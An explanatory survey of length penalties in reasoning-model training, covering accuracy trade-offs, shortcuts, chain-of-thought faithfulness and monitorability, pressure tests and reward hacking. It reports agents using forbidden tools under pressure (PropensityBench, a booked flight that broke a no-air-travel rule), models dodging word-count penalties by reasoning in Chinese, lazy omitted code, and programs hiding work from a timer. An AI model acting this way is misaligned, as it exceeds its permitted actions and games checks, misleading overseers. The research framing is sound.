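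A model that gives up on problems it solves one time in twenty saves a lot of tokens, but it also loses the rare successes it could have learned from. The rats solved the same problem by starting slowly. Moonshot AI found that the length penalty could slow down early training, so it trained without the penalty at first, then applied it for the rest of the run.

The opposite happens on easy problems. If all four rollouts are correct, they get the same reward for correctness, and their scores differ only by length. Suppose they have 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens. With a weight of 0.2 they score 1.10, 1.05, 1.00 and 0.90, and training favours the two shortest. This is sensible if the extra tokens were padding. But suppose the longer rollouts contain a 400-token check that corrects one answer in a hundred. The check adds 0.01 to the expected reward for correctness and takes 0.10 off the length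 reward, so the model learns to drop it.

The pressure to shorten answers can stay strong even when the length term has a small weight. In the DeepSeek version of the group method, training divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only in the length term, so the weight scales the advantages and the standard deviation equally and cancels out. The four advantages become 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52 whether the weight is 0.2 or 0.002.

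Arora and Zanette derived the same effect for their own formula. If the rewards of the correct rollouts are spread evenly, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest one an advantage of √3, or about 1.7, for any α. When they trained a model this way, its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply, so they left out the division. Moonshot AI also subtracts only the mean. If a designer keeps the division, lowering α to soften the penalty may change nothing on the easiest problems.

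### What happens to accuracy

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the four formulas under the same conditions. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, and measured accuracy and length on MATH-500 and on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,330 questions on many subjects. The table gives the results for the token budget and the Kimi formula.

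| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | Reasoning tokens | MMLU-Redux accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92% | 4,406 | 89% | 1,595 |
| with token budget | 91% | 1,781 | 86% | 588 |
| with Kimi formula | 91% | 855 | 87% | 382 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 89% | 5,497 | 87% | 2,221 |
| with token budget | 93% | 1,061 | 86% | 671 |
| with Kimi formula | 90% | 893 | 85% | 490 |
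| Olmo3-7B, original | 92% | 5,050 | 81% | 3,162 |
| with token budget | 93% | 3,410 | 80% | 1,763 |
| with Kimi formula | 90% | 1,467 | 77% | 590 |

On mathematics, using fewer tokens barely reduced accuracy. Qwen3-8B used 81% fewer tokens under the Kimi formula and lost one percentage point, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. On MMLU-Redux, accuracy fell in all six cases, by one to four points, and with over 5,000 questions the larger drops are probably real. The models were trained to be brief only on mathematics, so they may have learned how much working a competition problem needs and carried that brevity over to questions on law or medicine.

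The target-length formula did much worse with short targets. With a target of 512 tokens, Qwen3-4B got 69% on MATH-500, 20 points below the original model, and with a target of 3,000 it got 87%. Some loss at 512 tokens is to be expected, since that is less than a tenth of the usual reasoning length. But Olmo3-7B hardly learned to follow the targets. It wrote about 1,200 tokens when the target was 512 and about 1,400 when it was 3,000, and its accuracy stayed near 70% throughout.

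Aggarwal and Welleck had better results with their own model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics, its average length was within about 3% of the target, and its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the length. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than the same starting model did with its reasoning cut off at the limit. Training for brevity therefore teaches the model to reach an answer within the space it has, rather than just truncating a long one.

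The losses are clearer on harder problems. Hou and colleagues lowered the token budget in three rounds, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. They tested the models on MATH-500, Olympiad problems, AIME and AMC, an easier American competition.

| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Average tokens, before and after | AIME accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% → 57.4% | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4% → 27.1% |
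| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% → 63.2% | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% → 82.4% | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8% → 72.5% |

For QwQ-32B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the training saved about 4,270 tokens per question and produced about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. That is one extra wrong answer for every 133,000 tokens saved.

Both the reward and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep affected the trade-off between accuracy and length. After each round, Hou and colleagues kept the version with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on older AIME problems had dropped by no more than 10% in relative terms. With a stricter limit, the same training run might have given a more accurate model with longer responses.

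Tightening the token budget gradually helped the smaller models but not QwQ-32B. DeepScaleR reached 36.5% on AIME after three rounds of tightening, compared with 33.3% when training started at the 2,000-token limit. When the limit no longer applied at test time, all the models wrote more than 2,000 tokens on hard problems (QwQ-32B averaged 7,631 on AIME), so they had not simply learned to stop at a fixed length.

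The first row of the table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same model before any reinforcement learning. The model had been trained by imitation, and reinforcement learning usually improves such a model even without a length penalty, so this comparison hides part of the penalty's effect. A fairer baseline is the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Think Dense, Not Long*, using four sets of mathematics problems. The model scored 65.0% before reinforcement learning, 68.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 66.7% after training with a budget of 4,000 tokens. The score with the budget was therefore 1.7 points higher than the starting model's but 1.4 points lower than with ordinary training. The budget also reduced the average length from 6,061 tokens under ordinary training to 4,590.

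Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training procedure, not the penalty. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA kept the simplest penalty, cutting off long responses, but changed the rest of the procedure. Among other things, they normalised rewards over a whole batch of problems instead of one group at a time. They report responses over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than all previous methods they compared. If they are right, elaborate penalty formulas matter less than they seem to. Arora and Zanette's work also suggests this, since dividing by the standard deviation was enough to ruin an otherwise workable penalty.

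### A diluted baseline and a mismatched penalty

Peng and colleagues trace the lost accuracy to two faults in how a simple length penalty combines with group comparison. They analyse a gated penalty in which a correct answer scores 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer scores 0. (Here γ is the deduction per token, not a discount factor.)

The first fault concerns the baseline. To judge whether a correct answer is too long, training should compare it with the other correct answers. But the group average also includes the wrong answers, which contribute zeros. If n of G rollouts are correct and their average length is L, the advantage of a correct answer before any division is

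(1 − n/G) − γ × (length − (n/G) × L).

The formula compares the answer's length with a fraction n/G of the true average. In the four-rollout example, the correct answers average 400 tokens, but half the rollouts are wrong, so the comparison length is 200. At γ = 0.0005, the 600-token answer has an advantage of 0.3 when it should have 0.4, and the 200-token answer has 0.5 instead of 0.6.

Both correct answers lose the same 0.1, so the dilution doesn't change how strongly training prefers the shorter one. But it narrows the gap between correct and wrong answers, which weakens the incentive to answer correctly. This effect can matter most on hard problems, where wrong answers are common and correct ones tend to be long. The analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If only one rollout in a group is correct and its reward is positive, that division cancels its length penalty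 completely.

The second fault is that a fixed γ applies the same penalty per token to easy and hard problems. The model in this test averaged about 1,700 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and about 12,200 on the 2025 AIME. If γ were 0.0001, an average GSM8K answer would lose 0.17 points and an average AIME answer 1.22. A correct AIME answer would then score below a wrong one. A γ low enough to prevent this would barely penalize needless text in answers to easy problems.

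The measured results only partly fit this account. When Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR with a plain length penalty, its accuracy on AIME fell from 31.1% to 27.5%, as the argument predicts. But accuracy fell further on GSM8K, from 86.9% to 77.2%, where responses shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224. The penalty was therefore far too strong on easy questions rather than too weak. The likely reason, which Arora and Zanette found, is that this version of training divided by the standard deviation, so length became a full-strength signal in groups where every answer was correct, however small γ was.

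### Penalties that adjust to difficulty

Peng et al. and Tan et al. both use the model's own success rate to measure difficulty. The penalty can be strong when most rollouts in a group are correct, since the problem is then easy for the model, but should be weak when few are correct.

*Think Dense, Not Long* calculates two advantages and subtracts one from the other. The accuracy advantage compares a rollout's correctness with that of the rest of the group. The length advantage applies only to correct rollouts and compares each one's σ(z), as in Arora and Zanette's formula, with the average σ(z) of the other correct rollouts. The method multiplies the length advantage by n/G, the share of rollouts that are correct, and by a fixed weight.

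For the four rollouts from before, the accuracy advantage is 0.67 for each correct answer and −0.67 for each wrong one. With a weight of 0.2, the length term adds about 0.05 to the correct answer with 200 tokens and subtracts about 0.05 from the one with 600. The two wrong answers stay at −0.67 whether they have 200 tokens or 1,000. A short wrong answer therefore no longer scores higher than a long one, so training no longer rewards the model for giving up early.

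The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the easiest and hardest of the four test sets are:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Plain length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Token budget of 4,000 | 83.2% | 1,138 | 25.2% | 8,879 |
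| Difficulty-aware penalty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the difficulty-aware penalty cut token use by 37% on the easy set and 14% on the hard set, without a visible loss of accuracy. With DeepScaleR, however, accuracy on the hard set fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

Peng and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME dropped from 26.5% to 21.9%, back to the model's starting level. When they kept that adjustment but compared lengths across the whole group, accuracy barely changed (25.4% on AIME), but the responses were longer. This suggests that the mismatch with difficulty does more harm than the diluted baseline. The evidence is thin, though, because the 2025 AIME has 30 problems, so even with 16 attempts at each, the drop of 4.6 points amounts to fewer than two problems.

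Tan and colleagues let the penalty rise more gently with the number of correct rollouts. In their groups of eight, a rollout loses 0.07 points for each standard deviation of extra length when two rollouts are correct, and 0.16 when all eight are. They also use a second model to find the sentence where the right answer first appears. Training gives less credit to the tokens after that sentence, depending on how many restarts or expressions of doubt they contain. Finally, they always keep the advantage of a correct answer positive and never let that of a wrong answer rise above zero, so the length penalty can't reverse an advantage's sign. Suppose three rollouts are correct, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 after the length penalty, and a fourth is wrong and scores 0. The average is 0.575, so ordinary training would give the long correct solution a negative advantage and make it less likely.

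Tan and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters. It used 34% fewer tokens on AIME than the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.7% on the 2024 problems and from 42.0% to 39.2% on the 2025 ones. On the easier AMC and MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose by 1 to 2.5 points and responses shortened by about 34% or more. They suggest that the penalty may have removed complex steps the hard problems needed.

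A success rate is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If the model always solves a problem with a method that happens to work on it, the penalty is strongest, and training first eliminates the slower method that would also work on other problems.

### What developers disclose

Readers need to know a length penalty's formula, its weight and the stage of training at which it applies to judge its effect. *Kimi k1.5* gives the formula and says that training began without the penalty, but doesn't specify the weight. A model scores higher on average by giving up on a problem when its chance of solving it is below half the weight. Without the weight, we can't tell whether the model had a reason to abandon problems it solved one time in ten or only those it solved one time in a hundred.

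According to the report, Moonshot AI also removed training problems that were easy to guess. It asked a model to answer each problem without any reasoning and dropped those it guessed correctly within eight attempts. It also left out multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This precaution matters more when short answers earn a higher reward, because a model could otherwise learn to guess and skip the reasoning, and gating does not protect against lucky guesses.

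Moonshot AI also published results for a short-answer version of the model. It scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the full version, and 60.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.5%. The company shortened the reasoning in several ways, including a length penalty and merging models, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole gap. The pattern is still familiar, with a small loss on the easier set and a large one on the harder set.

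The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes how the South Korean company Naver trained a model with both of Aggarwal and Welleck's formulas. Each prompt included one of five limits, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Naver trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length formula, so that it learned to control its length, and then for about 100 steps with the upper-limit formula, so that it would write less where it could. The user can then choose a limit for each question, so the developer doesn't have to set one trade-off between length and quality for everybody.

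DeepSeek reportedly weakened the length penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of its V3.2 model meant for longer reasoning. If the two models differed only in this penalty, comparing them would show its effect at a much larger scale than the experiments above, most of which used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. But if DeepSeek also changed the training data, either change could explain a difference in their scores.

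## What models leave out when trained or told to be quick

Most accuracy figures for length penalties come from questions similar to those the models trained on. A model can keep its score on these questions even if it has stopped doing work that matters for other tasks.

### When a quicker method is a shortcut

A shortcut is a procedure that does as well as the full one on the cases the score covers but fails on other cases that the full one gets right. If every tray in training holds the right letters, the delivery robot earns the same for its deliveries whether or not it reads the addresses, so any reward for speed favours not reading them.

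More varied training can prevent this, but only if the awkward cases are common enough. Suppose reading takes five seconds, the score deducts 0.002 points per second, and a wrong delivery loses a whole point. Skipping the address gains 0.01 points per trip, so it pays as long as

share of scored trips with wrong letters < 0.002 × 5 = 0.01.

The robot learns to read the letters if one tray in 50 holds wrong ones, but it learns to skip reading them if only one in 200 does, even though the score now includes some of its failures.

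Skipping work is sometimes harmless. If a robot stops checking the names on letters in a tray that only ever holds one person's mail, it has become more efficient. To find out whether a shortcut is harmful, an experimenter has to test it on cases the score doesn't cover. Showing that the reward for speed caused the shortcut also requires a second model trained the same way but without that reward, because training on a narrow set of problems can change a model's habits by itself.

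### A misspelt word and some missing code

In early 2026, two researchers looked for shortcuts of this kind in a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's gated penalty, under which only correct answers lose points for length. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up, although they tested only one attempt per problem at each stage. They then gave it tasks unrelated to mathematics.

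In one task, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. The text contained one, "independant". Before the training, the model recited the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with a penalty weight of 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it went through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes.

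That makes about eight errors from the new method and eight from other causes. The original model made six errors, so the change of method explains most of the drop in accuracy. The model chose its method at the start of its reasoning, so training had changed its plan rather than just trimming a few words. It could still do the job properly, since it went back to checking every word when the researchers told it to work step by step.

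With samples of this size, a gap of ten points would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. The comparison is weaker, because the researchers compared the penalised model with the original rather than with one given the same mathematics training without the penalty. The mathematics training may therefore explain part of the gap. All the attempts also used the same text with the same mistake.

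The other task was refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does. The model received the code of a class, which is a group of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other method that used it, and return the complete code. This time the researchers included a model with 100 steps of ordinary training. The penalised model trained for 100 steps at a penalty weight of 0.4 and another 60 at 0.6, so it had a stronger penalty but also more training.

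On two of the programs, the penalised model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly, copied the class up to where the old method had been, and then often stopped. None of the later methods used the function, so the missing code needed no change. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one did need an edit, the model's performance recovered completely.

They consider this mild laziness because the model made every change that mattered. Whether the omission does harm depends on how the answer is used. A programmer who reads it as a list of changes loses nothing, but software that overwrites the old file with it will delete the missing methods. The instructions asked for the complete code, so the omission is a shortcut by the definition above.

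The omission probably happened because the penalty counted tokens in the answer as well as in the reasoning. Answers to mathematics problems are short, so training never taught the model that some tasks need long answers. A penalty on the reasoning alone would not have directly rewarded the model for returning less code. The omission was also hard to spot in advance. The researchers asked another language model to look for it in the chain of thought, which never mentioned it.

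Other tests found smaller changes or none. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalised models refused curtly more often and explained their refusals less often. The share of requests they complied with hardly changed, rising in some models and falling in others.

A judge model compared the answers of two versions of Qwen3-4B, trained for the same number of steps with and without the penalty, to 100 requests from real chats. It found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, hostile tone or the amount of information. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday use, but a test of this size could easily miss a fault that affects one answer in a hundred.

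The direct evidence for shortcuts comes from one misspelt word and two programs, and the researchers studied those programs closely because accuracy had dropped on them. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The researchers also couldn't cut Qwen3-4B's output below about 15% of its original length without damaging its abilities, so the effects of stronger compression are unknown.

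### Short explanations without a speed reward

A model can also stop explaining itself even when it isn't rewarded for speed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models at Meta that read a piece of content and a policy, reasoned through the policy step by step, and gave a verdict of true or false. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was right, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and in some cases there was almost nothing before the verdict.

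DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also rewarded for correct answers, but its responses grew longer, probably because writing out the steps of a competition problem helps a model solve it, while a moderation model can often guess the verdict from the content alone. If an explanation doesn't make a correct answer more likely, rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve it.

There may still have been some speed pressure. The group method's updates can depend on the length of a response, and Liu and colleagues changed how they normalised rewards to reduce this bias. A designer can therefore introduce a preference for short answers through the training algorithm, even if the reward doesn't include one.

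The collapse also made the models look more truthful. The measured rate of factual errors fell as the explanations shrank, but Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to there being fewer statements to get wrong. If one statement in ten is false, an explanation with ten statements contains one error on average and an explanation with two contains 0.2, even though each statement is equally likely to be false.

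Liu and colleagues tested whether the missing words mattered for the verdict by trying two additions to the reward. One rewarded explanations within a target range of lengths, and the other rewarded good reasoning, judged against a list of criteria such as whether the model had compared two profile pictures correctly. The table gives the results on one moderation task as F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

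| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus target length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus target length and quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Asking Qwen3-8B for longer explanations didn't help, so brevity alone was not its problem. Both models did best when the reward also covered what the explanation said. The margins of error are about ±0.1, so only the larger differences mean much. Still, the brief explanations look more like a shortcut than efficiency, because applying the policy carefully seems to have produced better verdicts.

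### Does the reasoning still explain the answer?

People who oversee reasoning models often read the chain of thought to find out why a model gave its answer. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability, a narrower property, is how well a reader can detect a particular influence on the answer, such as a leading remark in the question. A model pushed to keep its reasoning short might leave out the sentence that reveals the influence.

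Researchers disagree about whether training models to be quick reduces faithfulness, partly because they measure different things. Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty reduced faithfulness, but the two researchers who later ran the spelling test found that the penalty increased it in Qwen3-4B and two other models.

Both pairs used a hint test. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If it switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the test checks whether the reasoning mentions that influence.

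Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor". The newer experiments, on about 5,000 questions, used a judge model to apply a stricter standard, under which the reasoning had to treat the hint as a reason for the answer. A model that mentions the professor, says it will think for itself and then picks C passes the first test but fails the second. Counting any mention of the hint in the newer experiments gave figures close to Arora and Zanette's for all but one of the models, so most of the disagreement seems to come from the different definitions. The position of the hint in the prompt also made a considerable difference.

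One possible explanation for the increase is that short answers were more faithful to begin with, and training merely made them more common. The researchers tested this by grouping the original model's answers by length and working out

expected rate = sum over length groups of (new share of answers × original rate of faithfulness).

Suppose the original model was faithful in 60% of its short answers and 20% of its long ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall rate is 40%. If training raises the share of short answers to 80%, the expected rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If the trained model reaches 69%, the change in length explains 12 of the 29 extra points and leaves 17, or 59%, unexplained. The other figures are invented, but 59% is the actual unexplained share for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B. The researchers don't know what accounts for it.

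They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant factor. Because models tend to favour either "yes" or "no", the researchers put the question once in each direction. Where the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to report relying on it. The same was true when both models judged the original model's reasoning, so differences in the reasoning text do not fully explain the result.

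### Predicting what a model will do

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a broader measure of faithfulness. If an explanation is faithful, it should help us predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other language models a question and the reasoning model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. In one task, for example, both questions asked whether a patient had diabetes, and the two patients differed only in genetic risk. The predictors tried this with and without the chain of thought, and the measure is

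gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three formulas on three models, using three different targets for the target-length formula, which made 15 settings. The gain fell significantly in 11 of them. On Olmo3-7B, the target-length formula shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But shorter reasoning was not always less informative. On Qwen3-8B, the Kimi formula shortened the reasoning by 65%, and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

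In most of the settings where the gain from explanations fell, more than half of the fall came from less consistent answers, which limit how well anyone can predict the model. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict it more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation. Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation, and inconsistency limits them to 85%. Even a perfect explanation then closes only half of the gap between 70% and 100%, a gain of 50%. The experimenters found this limit by sampling ten answers per question and measuring how often the most common one came up.

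The diabetes task is the clearest example. The original Olmo3-7B model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with the target-length formula and a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of the prediabetic group and a quarter of those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed from that. The gain on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

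Someone who relies on the explanation to predict the next diagnosis gets the same result whether the explanation or the model has become worse. One could argue that only the model has become worse here. A doctor would also want to know that the model now classifies a quarter of patients with normal glucose as diabetic.

The reasoning itself did lose some information. When the related question led the model to change its answer, the chain of thought was already misleading before training, lowering the predictors' accuracy by two or three points. Training lowered it by another three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings. Other tasks improved. In predicting which bank customers would accept an offer, Qwen3-4B became more consistent under the target-length formula, and its gain rose by around 20 points.

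### Detecting an influence

Monitorability held up better. To measure it, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a misleading cue to a question and asked another model, which saw only the chain of thought, whether the cue had influenced the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both false alarms and missed influences. It also allows for the possibility that a model may give the suggested answer without being influenced by the cue.

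In one set of tests, the cue revealed what the user wanted to hear. For instance, a question about tax policy might come with messages showing the user's political views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Even models with very short reasoning tended to summarize the user's views first and relate their answers to them.

The other set used 150 medical questions, each with a claim that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less, but with a target of 512 tokens all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned what the colleagues thought but presented it as confirmation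 of its own clinical argument, so a reader would see the cue but have no reason to think it had determined the answer.

| Measure | What the reasoning has to reveal | Effect of length pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | that the model relied on the hint when it switched its answer | rose in all three models |
| Prediction gain | how the model will answer a similar question | fell in 11 of 15 settings |
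| Monitorability | whether a cue changed the answer, without false alarms | mostly held, but fell on medical questions at the shortest target |

The rise in the hint test and the fall in the prediction gain can both be real. A model can admit in one sentence that a professor's opinion decided its answer, but it may need much more text to explain how it would diagnose other patients. The hint test also covers only answers that switched, so a model can pass it and still be erratic on ordinary questions.

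The results for the medical cues are harder to reconcile with those of the hint test, because both measure whether a model admits an outside influence. The difference may come from the penalty. A model with a 512-token target loses points for going over, even when it needs the extra space, whereas Arora and Zanette's formula has no fixed limit. Running both measures on the same models with both penalties would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

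### When the reasoning no longer fits

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predict when a reward makes reasoning harder to read. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final answer and a part that depends on the text of the reasoning. The two parts conflict when the text that earns the most can't describe the work the answer needs, and the model then learns to write text that no longer shows how it reached the answer. When the text can still describe that work, the reward doesn't push the model to obscure its reasoning.

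A length penalty therefore starts to cause trouble when the work needs more space than the reward allows. Admitting the influence of a hint takes little space, so the prediction is that models will still do it. But for a calculation that involves keeping track of many steps, a model may have to use private abbreviations or do part of the work without writing it down.

Kaufmann and colleagues confirmed the prediction in simple tasks with a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. The drop at 512 tokens also fits it. But how much training had shortened a model's reasoning, relative to its original length, predicted the loss better than absolute length did. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a token budget, yet scored 0.49 on the medical questions, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. One possible reason is that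 a model that normally needs more words for the same work reaches the point of conflict sooner.

How the penalty measures length can also matter. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. Some models, though, learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. This lowers the word count without necessarily reducing the work, and it makes the text harder to follow for readers who don't know Chinese.

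### A deadline in the prompt

Training a model with a length penalty changes its parameters, so the habits it learns carry over to later tasks where nobody mentions time. A deadline in the prompt, by contrast, affects only the current conversation. In most tests the deadline isn't real, and the model gains nothing by meeting it. Any change in behaviour comes from what the model has already learned about urgent situations.

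*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure would lead models to use a dangerous tool. In each of 979 scenarios, the model works as an agent with a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returns an error, presented as a fault in the underlying software, so a model that follows the rules cannot finish the task.

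If the model hasn't used the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure and has up to 12 turns to respond to each. The six kinds of pressure include money, threats to replace the model, and time. Under time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2% to 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 79.0%. This happened even though the models, when asked directly, identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse.

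The averages cover all six kinds of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues report that every kind raised the rate, so time pressure had some effect, but their time-pressure messages contain more than a deadline. The messages also escalate in the consequences of delay, the urgency of the wording, the resources offered and the frequency of required progress reports. The senders also become more senior, from automatic notifications to company directors.

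Repetition is another complication, because a model under pressure has 13 rounds in which to use the forbidden tool, counting the one before the first message, and using it once is enough to count. A model with a constant 5% chance of using it in each round would do so in 49% of scenarios even without pressure. But repetition can't fully explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's result. It used the tool in 3.7% of scenarios in the first round, and at that rate it would have reached at most 39% by the end, but it reached 77.8%. Either the messages or the repeated failures of the safe tool must have raised the rate. More than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a new message, which suggests that the messages mattered.

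Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, used a wider range of tasks. They adapted 1,000 cases from tests of travel planning, web browsing and software tools, along with some medical emergencies, and ran them under low and high pressure. They measured how many rules a model followed and how often it reached its goal. If no plan within the rules could succeed, a well-explained refusal also counted as reaching the goal.

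| Model | Rules followed, low → high pressure | Goals reached, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but for most of them this did not lead to more success. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, also reached fewer goals. Jiang and Tang argue that capable models give up safety to succeed, and GPT-4o fits that account.

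High pressure here could mean a tight deadline, a small budget, broken tools or an upset user, often several at once. In a preliminary experiment, models also broke more rules when the task went on for more than 50 steps or the tools became unreliable, even when no one urged them to hurry. We therefore can't attribute the figures in the table to time pressure alone.

One example comes closer to isolating the effect of urgent wording. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent searched the trains, found none that would arrive in time, and booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, it refused and explained that no permitted route was available. The deadline was the same in both versions, so the difference came from the emphasis on urgency, not the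 lack of time. However, this is a single case that Jiang and Tang chose as an illustration.

They also tried removing the pressure before it reached the system's planning component. A separate call to the model first reduced the user's messages and the error reports to a neutral summary. Under high pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro then followed 55.8% of the rules instead of 46.8%, while GPT-4o improved only from 54.5% to 56.1%. When asked to review its own plan for violations instead, GPT-4o followed slightly fewer rules than before. The summary removed both urgent language and the record of failed attempts, so either change could have caused the improvement.

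To measure the effect of a deadline alone, an experiment needs a permitted method that works but takes longer than the forbidden one. If the permitted method takes 60 minutes and the forbidden one takes 10, an experimenter could set the deadline at 90 minutes in some runs and 30 in others, keeping everything else the same, including the tone. A model that uses the forbidden method when it has 90 minutes is hurrying for no reason, while a model with 30 minutes has to either miss the deadline or break the rule. Neither *PropensityBench* nor the Tokyo example makes this comparison, because in both, the job can't be done within the rules, however much time there is.

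## Reward hacking when the score is a running time

A shortcut at least does the job on the cases the score covers, but a reward hack may not do it at all, as with the delivery robot that only trips the mail-room sensor. Programs scored by their running time are some of the clearest examples, because anyone can rerun the program with a better timer and check whether the speedup was real.

### A definition that compares two scores

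Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of reward hacking in 2022. It compares a true score, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the score that training uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy return of π′ > proxy return of π, but true return of π′ < true return of π.

An agent that switches from π to π′ gains on the proxy and does worse at what the designer wants.

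Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds. One agent rewrites it to take 5, and the timer correctly shows that it is twice as fast. Another agent leaves the calculation as it was but hides most of it from the timer. Hiding it adds a little work, so the program takes 10.1 milliseconds while the timer shows 0.5. The second program therefore appears 20 times as fast as the original, although it is slightly slower.

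Skalse and colleagues also proved that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy. Roughly, this is because a small change in the policy changes both scores a little, and unless the two always rise and fall together, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Almost every practical score is therefore hackable, so the practical questions are whether training leads the agent to such a change and how much harm the change does.

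The definition also covers cases that nobody would call cheating. If the people in the delivery robot's building are in no hurry, the score with the 20-point gap is hackable, because it favours the short way past the stairs and they would prefer the long one. The robot still delivers the mail and the score counts every fall correctly, and the only error is that the score gives speed too much weight relative to falls.

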